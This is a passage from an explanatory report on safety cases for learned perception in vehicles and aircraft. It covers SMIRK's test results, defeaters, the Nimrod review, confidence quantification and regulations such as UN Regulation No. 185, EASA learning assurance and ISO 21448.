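| Groups of five frames with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% or 3% |

The network alone produced too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solved that problem but made SMIRK miss about 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. The miss rate was still below its limit, and accepting more misses may be reasonable because unnecessary braking can also be fatal.

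However, the average does not show how unevenly the misses were distributed. Of the 2,762 additional misses at all distances, 2,546 were images of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. The anomaly detector had apparently flagged some views of him as unfamiliar objects. On a real road, such an error would put one group of people at much greater risk than the rest.

The last row of the table has two limits because the published case is inconsistent. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame groups to have more than one miss, but the test report uses a limit of 3%. SMIRK's failure rate of 2.3% therefore passes the test but violates the requirement. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because Borg and colleagues published everything.

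In simulator tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK slowed the car from 11 to 3 metres per second before one impact, but barely slowed it from 16 before the other. It never braked for the simple shapes that stood in for other objects.

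These results support a claim about SMIRK in its simulator, and Borg and colleagues state that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They warn in particular about the evidence on false detections. A simulated scene contains only what a programmer puts there, so SMIRK never encountered the postboxes, posters and shadows of an ordinary street.

### Driving models without a separate perception module

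All of these cases assume that the car has a perception component whose output engineers can test. An end-to-end driving model is one trained system that turns sensor signals into a planned path or a control command. *SafeDrive* (2026) gives the main reason for building such models, which is that errors in a conventional system pass from perception to prediction to planning. Training everything together can reduce this problem.

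It also leaves nowhere to apply a requirement such as "detect stop signs in 95% of frames", because a model might stop correctly at every sign without producing any signal that an engineer could identify as a detection. The safety case can include claims about the car's behaviour, such as "the car stops before the line", but engineers can't divide the evidence between perception and planning. Almost all of it has to come from closed-loop tests of the whole model, and rare failures require a large number of trials.

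Liao and colleagues note that many recent models still produce detections, tracks and maps before planning a path, partly to make the models easier to interpret. Engineers can test these outputs, but the test results are relevant to safety only if the planned path depends on the outputs.

The evidence on this is mixed. Changing the detection loss also lowered the collision rate of *SparseDrive*, the planner that Liao and colleagues retrained. But in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026), adding modules that detect objects or label parts of the image changed the overall driving scores of several models by at most 0.3 points out of 100. A model that drives equally well with and without a detector may be getting its information from elsewhere. If so, the detector's accuracy would do little to explain why the car brakes. Engineers could test this by deleting an object from the detector's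 output and seeing whether the planned path changes.

Some newer models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, take spoken or written instructions as well as camera images, and produce both driving actions and explanations in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two GSN patterns for them. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other for arguing that it carries out safe ones. Both divide the argument by situation, such as crossing a junction, changing lanes, overtaking or reversing.

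Engineers fill in the patterns by extending the usual hazard analysis. For each situation, they list the harm a dangerous instruction could cause and what should happen after a safe one. Yu and colleagues applied the method to SimLingo, a model that drives with a single camera in the CARLA simulator, and published part of the resulting safety case.

The patterns address a hazard that AMLAS does not specifically cover, but they do not solve the perception problem. "Turn left now" is a safe instruction on an empty road but dangerous if a motorcycle is coming. If the model has missed the motorcycle, it has no basis for refusing the instruction. The SimLingo case includes a goal that the model processes camera information properly, but Yu and colleagues leave to future work the patterns for uncertainty and for conflicts between visual and text input.

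## How much confidence does a safety case deserve?

SMIRK's developers had no product to sell, yet their safety case contained two different limits for the same requirement. A company that needs approval has more reason to overlook such an inconsistency, and outsiders rarely see its safety case.

### Looking for support instead of faults

People who write a safety case already know what they want to conclude, so they tend to look for evidence that the system is safe and give less weight to evidence that it isn't. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems that Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has raised in work such as *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She has also suggested that regulators who read a safety case start to think like its writers when they should be challenging them.

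The best-known example is a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto hot pipes (Haddon-Cave, 2017). BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had already drawn up a safety case for the aircraft. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers.

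According to the Review, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the safety case became a box-ticking exercise. Thirty years of successful flying is evidence of safety, but it has the same limits as a clean test record. A fleet that has a certain kind of fire once every 50 years on average has a 55% chance of going its first 30 years without one.

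People disagree about what the accident shows. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes the use of safety cases as a major contributor to it. Haddon-Cave concluded more narrowly that a case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. He recommended a new approach to safety cases, which was among the 80 of his 84 recommendations that the British government accepted, according to a December 2009 statement.

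The usual remedy is independent review, but the reviewer needs time, access to the evidence and the freedom to reject the case. Having an outsider involved was not enough in the Nimrod case, which had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ.

Confirmation bias is not unique to safety cases. Ladkin (2014), on the System Safety mailing list, asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs under the conventional American system wouldn't suffer from it just as badly. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, still consider it a credible objection to safety cases. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research showing that producing a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

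### Listing the reasons a claim may be wrong

Another remedy is to make the search for faults part of the safety case. In the Assurance 2.0 method (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), engineers first build the argument for safety, then look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or the argument for it may be wrong. They try to resolve each defeater by finding new evidence or changing the claim, then record the remaining doubts and decide whether they can accept them.

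Adelard, a British safety consultancy, has published templates that apply this to machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote them, distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim without showing that it is false.

Suppose a robotaxi will run day and night in one city, and its detector is allowed to miss at most 1.5% of pedestrians. The engineers test the detector on 10,000 images, each of a different pedestrian, and it misses 110, or 1.1%. In the safety case, they claim that the test images represent the roads where the robotaxi will drive, and their evidence is a map showing that the images come from every district.

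A reviewer points out that the map doesn't show the time of day. This is an undercutting defeater, because the images could still be representative. The engineers then find that only 200 of the images, or 2%, show night scenes, while 20% of the driving will be at night. This is a rebutting defeater, because they now know the claim is false.

It also changes the result. The detector missed 12 of the 200 pedestrians at night (6%) and 98 of the 9,800 in daylight (1%). With 20% of the driving at night, the expected miss rate is

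$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 6\% = 2.0\%,$$

which is above the limit.

But with only 200 night images, the true miss rate at night could be anywhere from about 3% to 10%, which puts the overall rate between 1.4% and 2.8%. The engineers can improve the detector, restrict the taxi to daylight, or collect more night images to narrow these ranges. For unrepresentative data, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest adding images, justifying how the team collected them, and comparing how features are distributed. They also suggest continuing to collect data, because conditions change.

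Each answer can raise new doubts, such as whether the new night images include unlit streets. The method makes people look for faults, but it can't show that they have found them all.

Counting resolved defeaters is a poor measure of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 9|10 means that engineers have resolved nine of ten defeaters. The notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. The nine might concern small labelling errors, while the tenth concerns missing night images. A team could also improve its score by listing defeaters that are easy to resolve. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore say that confidence should depend on the severity of the defeaters as well as their number.

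In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers often handle defeaters inconsistently and document them poorly, which makes it possible to game an audit. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised the doubt and with what expertise, where the doubt applies, how serious it is, how the team answered it and what risk remains. The cards also preserve rejected objections so that a later reviewer can check whether the team was right to dismiss them. They have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet studied whether the cards help reviewers.

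### Complete in form, weak in content

A safety case can have evidence under every claim and still be weak. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) gives an example based on a published method for rating a hazard log, a project's list of known dangers. The method rates the log on whether a different person checked it, whether the responsible manager is on record, and whether there are attendance records for the hazard workshops and information about the staff's competence.

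Graydon and Holloway, who worked at NASA, imagine two engineers with a long history of incompetence. One compiles the log and the other checks it. The files document everything, including that history. The answer to all four questions is yes, so the method can give very high confidence in a worthless log.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, requires more than this. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026), an argument is valid under the standard only if evidence supports every claim and factual, objective data support that evidence. An assessor can check the first condition by looking for claims without evidence. To check the second, the assessor has to open the test reports and examine the images, labels and limits, which is how someone would find a mismatch like the one in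 SMIRK's case.

The standard also introduced safety performance indicators. Each one is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds. Some indicators, such as the number of crashes, show harm only after it has happened. Others, such as the number of low-confidence detections, give early warning.

Choosing indicators can expose gaps before the car is in use. If engineers claim that a detector is "robust in rain" but can't name a measurement that would count against the claim, they probably haven't defined it well enough to test.

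### Putting a number on confidence

An assessor may have hundreds of claims to weigh, so researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence the whole argument deserves. One approach, subjective logic, describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ observations for the claim and $s$ against it, a common choice is

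$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Herd and Heinemann apply this to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. If it had found only 22 cones and missed one, the belief would be 0.88 and the uncertainty 0.08.

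The belief of 0.956 is close to the share of cones the network found, and it doesn't depend on what share would be safe. If safety required finding 99% of cones, the same test would be strong evidence that the network is inadequate, but the belief would still be 0.956. The uncertainty depends only on the number of cones, not on whether they resemble cones on real roads. Herd and Heinemann add uncertainty to allow for doubts about the data, but someone has to choose how much to add.

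To combine two independent opinions $A$ and $B$ about the same claim, subjective logic uses

$$b = \frac{b_A u_B + b_B u_A}{u_A + u_B - u_A u_B},$$

with the same formula for disbelief. The less uncertain opinion counts for more.

Graydon and Holloway show how this can go wrong, using a published example about an airport X-ray scanner. They suppose that a mathematical proof supports the claim that the software works correctly, but that a test of the software fails:

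| Evidence about the software | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Failed test | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Proof and failed test combined | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| The same, plus a code inspection that finds no fault | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.02 |

The inspection is weak evidence, with a belief of only 0.60, but it is enough to make the combined evidence favour the software. Belief in the larger claim, that the scanner will not give anyone too much radiation, is 0.91. This high figure is partly justified, because the scanner also has a timer that should cut off the beam if the software fails. But a manager who saw only the 0.91 would not know that a test had failed. Engineers should find out why it failed, since a wrong compiler setting, for example, could make the program unsafe even if the proof and the inspection were both correct.

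Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods for quantifying confidence in safety cases and found that nine gave implausible results. In one, lowering the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Another gave a belief of 0.77 for a system with 21 hazards, despite strong evidence that one of them was not controlled. When they merged 19 of the other hazards into one, belief fell to 0.08, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

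Graydon and Holloway accept that these methods may work well in most cases and fail only in unusual ones, but say it would take research on typical analysts and arguments to show this. They found only two empirical studies of the methods: an experiment with 31 students and a survey in which 13 of 21 experts agreed that one method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared confidence with how safe systems turned out to be.

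Another answer is to use numbers for only part of the judgement. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) repeats Bloomfield and Rushby's view that no single measurement can capture confidence, so their method keeps unresolved doubts separate. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's numerical method and leaves open whether the result is worth the effort.

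### Updating confidence from data gathered in use

Evidence gathered before deployment can go out of date, so Herd and Heinemann update the opinion about their cone detector while the car is driving. They group camera frames into sets of ten and count a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a fixed distance.

Simply adding the new counts to the old ones would hide most problems. If two frames in a set of ten were violations, the belief would fall only from 0.956 to 0.955. Herd and Heinemann therefore add a penalty that moves part of the belief to disbelief. The penalty is proportional to the disbelief from the new frames alone, which here is 2/12, or 0.17. If the penalty moved that share of the belief, the belief would drop to about 0.80.

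In one simulated drive, the detector missed several cones that were probably partly hidden. Belief in the claim fell at once and then slowly recovered. The rule partly answers Graydon and Holloway, because many earlier successes no longer mask a new failure. But belief recovers after enough good frames even if nobody has found the cause of the failure. Herd and Heinemann suggest that operators could set a level of disbelief at which they must act.

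The simulator also supplied the monitor with the position of every cone, which a car on a real road would not have. The method assumes that each set of frames is independent of the last, which is unlikely while the car is driving past the same roadworks.

### Safety cases that AI drafts or attacks

Writing and challenging a large safety case takes experts a lot of time, and language models can do part of this work. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied 171 defeaters that a language model wrote for two industrial safety cases. One case covered a car's adaptive cruise control, and the other covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

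Two human reviewers scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it stated what was wrong, where in the case the problem lay and why it mattered. One defeater said that the effectiveness of the cruise control's radar and machine learning was uncertain because nobody had analysed how they worked internally, a doubt an engineer could raise about almost any neural network. It scored 1 for its vague description of the problem, 0 for location because it didn't identify a specific claim, and 2 for why the problem mattered.

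The reviewers often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On why the cruise-control defeaters mattered, the reviewers gave the same score in 42 of 75 cases, about as often as expected by chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained an automatic grader on defeaters that the reviewers had scored alike. It reached an average F1 score of 0.84, and its scores agreed with individual reviewers' scores more closely than the reviewers' scores agreed with each other. The grader could save time by filtering out vague objections. But it was trained to reproduce human scores, and the researchers did not test whether high-scoring defeaters reveal real dangers more often than low-scoring ones.

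Rohlinger and colleagues summarise mixed results from earlier work. GPT-4 had moderate success at drafting safety cases but lacked some knowledge of the systems. A 2025 comparison rated language models' output "relatively good" but not good enough for critical systems without human involvement. Another 2025 study found that the supposed defeaters tended to be hazards or failure conditions rather than flaws in the argument. A list of these can still be useful, but it doesn't replace a proper hazard analysis. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, so these results probably understate what AI can now do.

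*LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models to review whole safety cases, guided by formal rules about how the parts should connect. But if the same model drafts and reviews a case, it may miss the same problem both times, just as two sensors can miss the same object. Even a much better model can't determine from the text alone whether the test images match the city's streets, because that requires the images and data from the streets.

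### Do safety cases make systems safer?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who develop safety case methods at the University of York, call the evidence for the value of safety cases weak. The main review relied on published literature and on interviews in which people described their own experience. Habli and colleagues describe reports from large projects that used safety cases successfully as "little more than detailed anecdotes".

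Better evidence is hard to get. Companies keep their safety cases confidential, and few would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. Accidents are also rare. If 10% of projects had a serious accident within five years and safety cases cut that to 5%, a trial would need more than 400 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

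Most other safety methods lack such evidence too, so Habli and colleagues argue that researchers should compare safety cases with the alternatives. They outline an aircraft software study that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that the existing software standard requires. Researchers would first use interviews and observation to see whether each method helped engineers understand how the software could contribute to an accident. They would then count safety incidents over five years of operation.

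Habli and colleagues suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system, which engineers already understand well, but might reduce incidents for an aircraft that taxis by itself. No study has yet tested this, but if they are right, safety cases would be most useful for systems such as learned perception, which engineers have less experience with.

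## What do regulators require before deployment?

The new international rules for automated driving centre on safety cases, though there is little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents. Regulators chose safety cases partly because the established way of certifying software reveals very little about a neural network.

### Why checking the code is not enough

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, assigns software a level based on the consequences of its failure, from A for software that could bring down the aircraft to E for software with no effect on safety. Engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until they are detailed enough to code, and record which lines of code implement each requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests have to run every statement. At level B, they also have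 to take every decision both ways, and at level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

Suppose an aircraft should climb if an intruder is present and less than 30 seconds away. At level A, three tests are enough for this decision: an intruder at 20 seconds, an intruder at 40 seconds, and no intruder with the timer at 20 seconds. If the programmer forgot the time limit, the second test would expose the mistake.

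The network that detects the intruder is software too, but its code is mostly a few routines that multiply numbers, add them up and replace negative results with zero. Processing a single image runs these routines millions of times, so one test can exercise every line of code even if the network misses the aircraft in the image. The network's behaviour depends on its parameters. The detector built by Smyers and colleagues had 11.2 million of them, and no engineer can identify which ones fulfil the requirement "detect gliders".

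*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from the aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, described the problem to the American regulator. Conventional certification assumes that people design software for other people to understand, and that they can trace the code back to what the system is supposed to do. In machine learning, training produces the detailed design, and nobody can trace it in this way.

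Road vehicles have a similar standard, ISO 26262. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could prevent it. A higher rating calls for more rigorous development, including tests that cover the code more thoroughly. The standard deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

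### Hazards when nothing is broken

A detector can miss a white lorry against a bright sky while the camera, the computer and the code all work as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. Engineers applying it look for design weaknesses, such as poor detection at low contrast, and for the conditions that make them dangerous, such as the bright sky. They also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep because the car seems to be driving well.

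The standard divides scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system is dangerous in them. If a known scenario is dangerous, the developers can improve the system or exclude the scenario from the design domain. They also have to keep searching for unknown dangerous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

A standard estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, gives a sense of how much they have yet to find. If $n_1$ is the number of kinds of dangerous condition that have turned up exactly once in $T$ hours of driving, then

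$$\text{rate at which new kinds appear} \approx \frac{n_1}{T}.$$

Suppose 10,000 hours of test driving have revealed 40 kinds of condition that confuse the detector, 12 of which occurred only once. The developers should expect to meet a new kind about every 830 hours. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the new kinds will be, and it applies only to driving like that in the test.

ISO 21448 does not set a universal limit on remaining risk, so the developer has to justify one. It also gives much less detail on training data than ISO/PAS 8800, the later specification behind the stop-sign example.

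### Learning assurance in aviation

EASA's replacement for tracing requirements to code is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in the way a model learns. For an aircraft detector, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Engineers define the operating conditions and the performance the detector needs, starting from the aircraft's safety assessment.
2. They set requirements for the data and check that the images are accurate, complete and representative.
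3. They train the model, record their choices, and test whether it performs well on new images and tolerates small disturbances.
4. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and repeat the checks there.
5. They verify the finished component against the original requirements using independent data.

The process resembles AMLAS and has the same difficulty at the second step, where the developers may leave a condition that matters off their list.

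EASA (2026) described its AI proposals to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September. In November 2025 it had published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA wants the specifications to cover the aviation domains named in the Act first and perhaps others later. In June 2026 it published a proposed third issue of its concept paper, which gives guidance and prepares for future rules.

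The proposals classify systems by how much they leave to people. Level 0 covers information processing with no link to a decision. At level 1, AI assists a person who decides. At level 2, it takes decisions or actions under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The same camera-based neural network could therefore be at level 1 if it alerts a pilot to traffic and at level 3 if it steers an aircraft with no pilot. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because people can trust a system too much or too little.

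It also suggests questions for authorities to ask an applicant, such as whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and how the operator will notice declining performance. Another question is which evidence the authority's own staff can review and which needs an independent assessor. A regulator whose staff cannot examine a training set has to take much of the safety case on trust.

### A joint standard with a limited scope

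EASA's specifications set the objectives an applicant must meet, and an industry standard could provide an accepted way to meet them. SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019 and have been working on one since, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

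The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and do not change in use. It also excludes any function whose failure would be more serious than level C, or "major". For large airliners, a major failure significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, and the usual limit is about one per 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours.

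Keeping learned components out of the most critical functions leaves them in a range where testing can provide real evidence. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets the limit for major failures takes 300,000 flight hours without one, which 100 aircraft flying eight hours a day would complete in about a year. The same fleet would need about 10,000 years to show that a system meets the limit for catastrophic failures. DO-178C itself, however, does not convert its software levels into failure rates.

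The committee's presentation describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable only if the thresholds apply to a measure that reflects danger. In the tests by Smyers and colleagues, the detector with the higher recall had more near-collisions, so a recall threshold could have favoured the more dangerous detector. However, the draft leaves performance requirements to the engineers responsible for the whole system, who are better placed to consider the consequences of a missed detection.

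American and European requirements may also differ. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) compares the FAA's and EASA's emerging approaches and suggests how they could coexist if the agencies cannot harmonise them. Until a common standard exists, an applicant must agree with the authorities on what evidence they will accept. Daedalean was still going through this process in 2025. Its PilotEye system tells a pilot about nearby traffic, and the pilot decides how to avoid it.

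Authorities have approved road vehicles that depend on learned perception. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot for motorway traffic at up to 60 kilometres per hour, with a driver ready to take over. The approval covers the automated lane-keeping system as a whole and does not certify its neural networks separately, so another manufacturer could not rely on it to use the same networks in a different car.

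### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN forum that sets international vehicle standards, adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that they share most of their technical content but have different legal effects. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. It binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and it has no force in a country until that country turns it into national rules.

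In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. That is later than UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* suggested when it reported that the rules would probably enter into force in about a month.

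Both sets of rules apply to systems that perform the whole driving task within a stated design domain, including systems that need a person to take over when they ask. A manufacturer has to provide four main things:

- **A safety management system.** This is the company's organisation for finding and controlling risks throughout the life of the system. An authority or assessor audits it.
- **Credible tests.** The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and shows that each test environment is suitable for the claim it supports.
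- **A safety case.** Its claims, arguments and evidence have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Monitoring in use.** The manufacturer keeps checking the system after release and reports safety problems to the authority. The car carries a recorder for safety-relevant data.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations, reports that Japan's representative, a co-chair of the drafting group, told a WP.29 meeting in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on fixed tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the safety case as the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation. A fixed test would be easier to enforce, but a manufacturer could train its network to pass it and still produce a car that fails in conditions the test doesn't cover.

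The audit provides the weakest evidence about perception, because a well-organised developer can still build a poor detector. SMIRK's developers followed every stage of AMLAS, yet their anomaly detector rejected many images of a construction worker.

The requirement for credible tests could be more useful. Sidley reports that authorities could examine the simulation tools and ask for demonstrations or further tests. But they could miss a flaw if they examined the wrong part of the simulator. In the small-car experiments of Lambertenghi and colleagues, the simulator's weakness was in its sensor data, so an assessor who checked only steering and braking would have accepted it.

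Mutual recognition is also harder for a safety case than for a headlamp. Countries can rely on one another's headlamp approvals because they all use the same measurements. Assessing a safety case requires judgement, so a country that recognises a foreign approval also accepts the foreign authority's judgement. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that receive an approval from abroad. The British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval.

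### Who is the competent and careful driver?

The UN rules require an automated system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", but let the manufacturer decide how to make the comparison. A proposed amendment to the official guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes this driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They could combine several approaches, but could not assume that any one was better than the others.

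One approach compares crash rates. The American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles includes crashes by drunk, tired and reckless drivers, so a careful driver's rate must be lower. If it were half that, the RAND calculation would require about 550 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. The careful driver's rate is also hard to estimate, because few records show how many miles careful people drive.

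Another approach is to simulate a careful driver in the same scenario as the automated car, which should avoid any crash that the simulated driver can avoid. UN Regulation No. 157, an earlier rule for automated lane keeping, includes such a model for when another car cuts in. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 kilometres per hour, the car travels 19 metres in that time.

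The comparison is precise and can be made without any deaths occurring, but it assumes that the modelled driver always sees the other car. If the test also gives the automated system perfect information about that car, it compares reaction times and leaves out perception. To include perception, the manufacturer would have to show that real sensors detect the other car at least as early as a careful person would, in rain and low sun as well as on a clear day.

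### What the rules still leave open

The drafting group expects to amend the rules at least twice, with its final proposals due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In November 2026 the UN working party that oversees the group submitted a guidance document to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

Some of the problems are in the text of Regulation No. 185. A September 2026 paper from the United Kingdom, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements with no instructions for assessing them and assessments with no matching requirement. An authority could complete every listed assessment and still leave a requirement unchecked.

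Japan told the group that end-to-end driving models make it harder to see why a car acted as it did, to reproduce the behaviour, and to find the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues first and then deciding whether such models need their own requirements. The existing rules do not require a separate perception component, so a manufacturer can already submit a safety case for an end-to-end model, though the authority would have less evidence about the intermediate steps.

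The Netherlands has proposed adding an AI management system, which would cover data, training, testing and changes to the model. One stated benefit is that manufacturers would not need a new approval for each model update. That would let them correct a dangerous fault faster. But the authority would then rely on the manufacturer's process to catch any new fault that retraining introduces. The proposal would be safer if it required manufacturers to repeat their critical tests after every update and send the authority the results.

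### How national rules differ

The European Union (2024) defines type approval as a procedure in which an authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant requirements. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) sets specific rules for fully automated vehicles. It contained many elements of the later UN regulation, including a safety management system, traffic scenarios, checks on simulation tools and reports to authorities on data from vehicles in use.

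The 2022 text also gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation for services comparable to existing transport. This is well below the American death rate, which at 25 miles per hour corresponds to about 2.7 deaths in the same number of hours. Supporting a claim to meet the limit by road testing alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. In practice, the manufacturer has to use other measures and methods, which the text permits.

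Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain will require government authorisation for a vehicle to drive itself, in addition to technical approval. The government will also license certain operators and monitor vehicles in use. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to supply much of the technical basis for approval. The government's draft Statement of Safety Principles includes obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards and protecting vulnerable road users. ITS UK, an industry association, supports the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) but asks for clear definitions, objective measurements and practical requirements for evidence. Without these, "responding to hazards" could mean detecting a pedestrian at 80 metres or at 30 metres.

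China has chosen a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. It applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) reports that the system must be as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver. If a car needs its driver to take over, it must monitor whether the driver can. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to the safest state it can, preferably by stopping at the roadside. China's representative told the UN group that the national rules build on the global draft but add more detailed provisions.

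The United States does not approve vehicle types before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test the vehicles and order recalls afterwards. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically covered automated driving systems. Many existing standards assume a human driver, and NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) examines how 81 of them would apply to automated vehicles. Removing the requirement for a steering wheel may make an automated vehicle legal to sell, but it doesn't show that the vehicle can detect pedestrians.

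NHTSA took several steps in 2026 that could lead to stricter requirements. In January it requested comments on the draft global regulation in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Countries in the agreement are expected to begin the process of adopting a global regulation or explain why they cannot. In July the agency began updating its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases, testing and driverless deployment. The comment period runs until July 2027. NHTSA also sought to renew its crash-reporting requirements in a shorter form focused on the most important safety information.

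| Rules | What the developer submits before deployment | Who checks it | What follows deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 (not yet in force) | Safety management system, safety case and results from several kinds of test | The approval authority of one country, whose approval others recognise | Monitoring and reports by the manufacturer |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety management system, safety concept, scenarios and test results | A national approval authority | Reports to the authority on data from use |
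| British Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (detailed rules in preparation) | Evidence for technical approval and for authorisation under the safety principles | Approval authority and government | Monitoring in use and, for some services, operator licensing |
| Chinese standard GB 44721:2026 (from July 2027) | Evidence that the system meets the standard | National authorities | Government supervision, including recalls |
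| US federal rules | No safety case for the automated driving system | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicle | Crash reports to NHTSA, which can investigate and order recalls |

Some American states fill part of the gap with their own rules. California, for example, requires permits for testing and for driverless service, so a company may face a substantial review there that it would not face in another state.

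### Is the public part of the experiment?

Type approval normally settles the important questions before a vehicle is sold. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026) argues that the EU's 2022 regulation no longer does this. Eriksson starts from three reasons the sociologist Jenna Burrell gave for why outsiders cannot understand an algorithm: companies keep it secret, most people lack the technical knowledge, and a learned model can be hard even for experts to interpret. He adds a fourth, which is that some behaviour appears only when a car interacts with an open environment, so full access to the software would not reveal it in advance.

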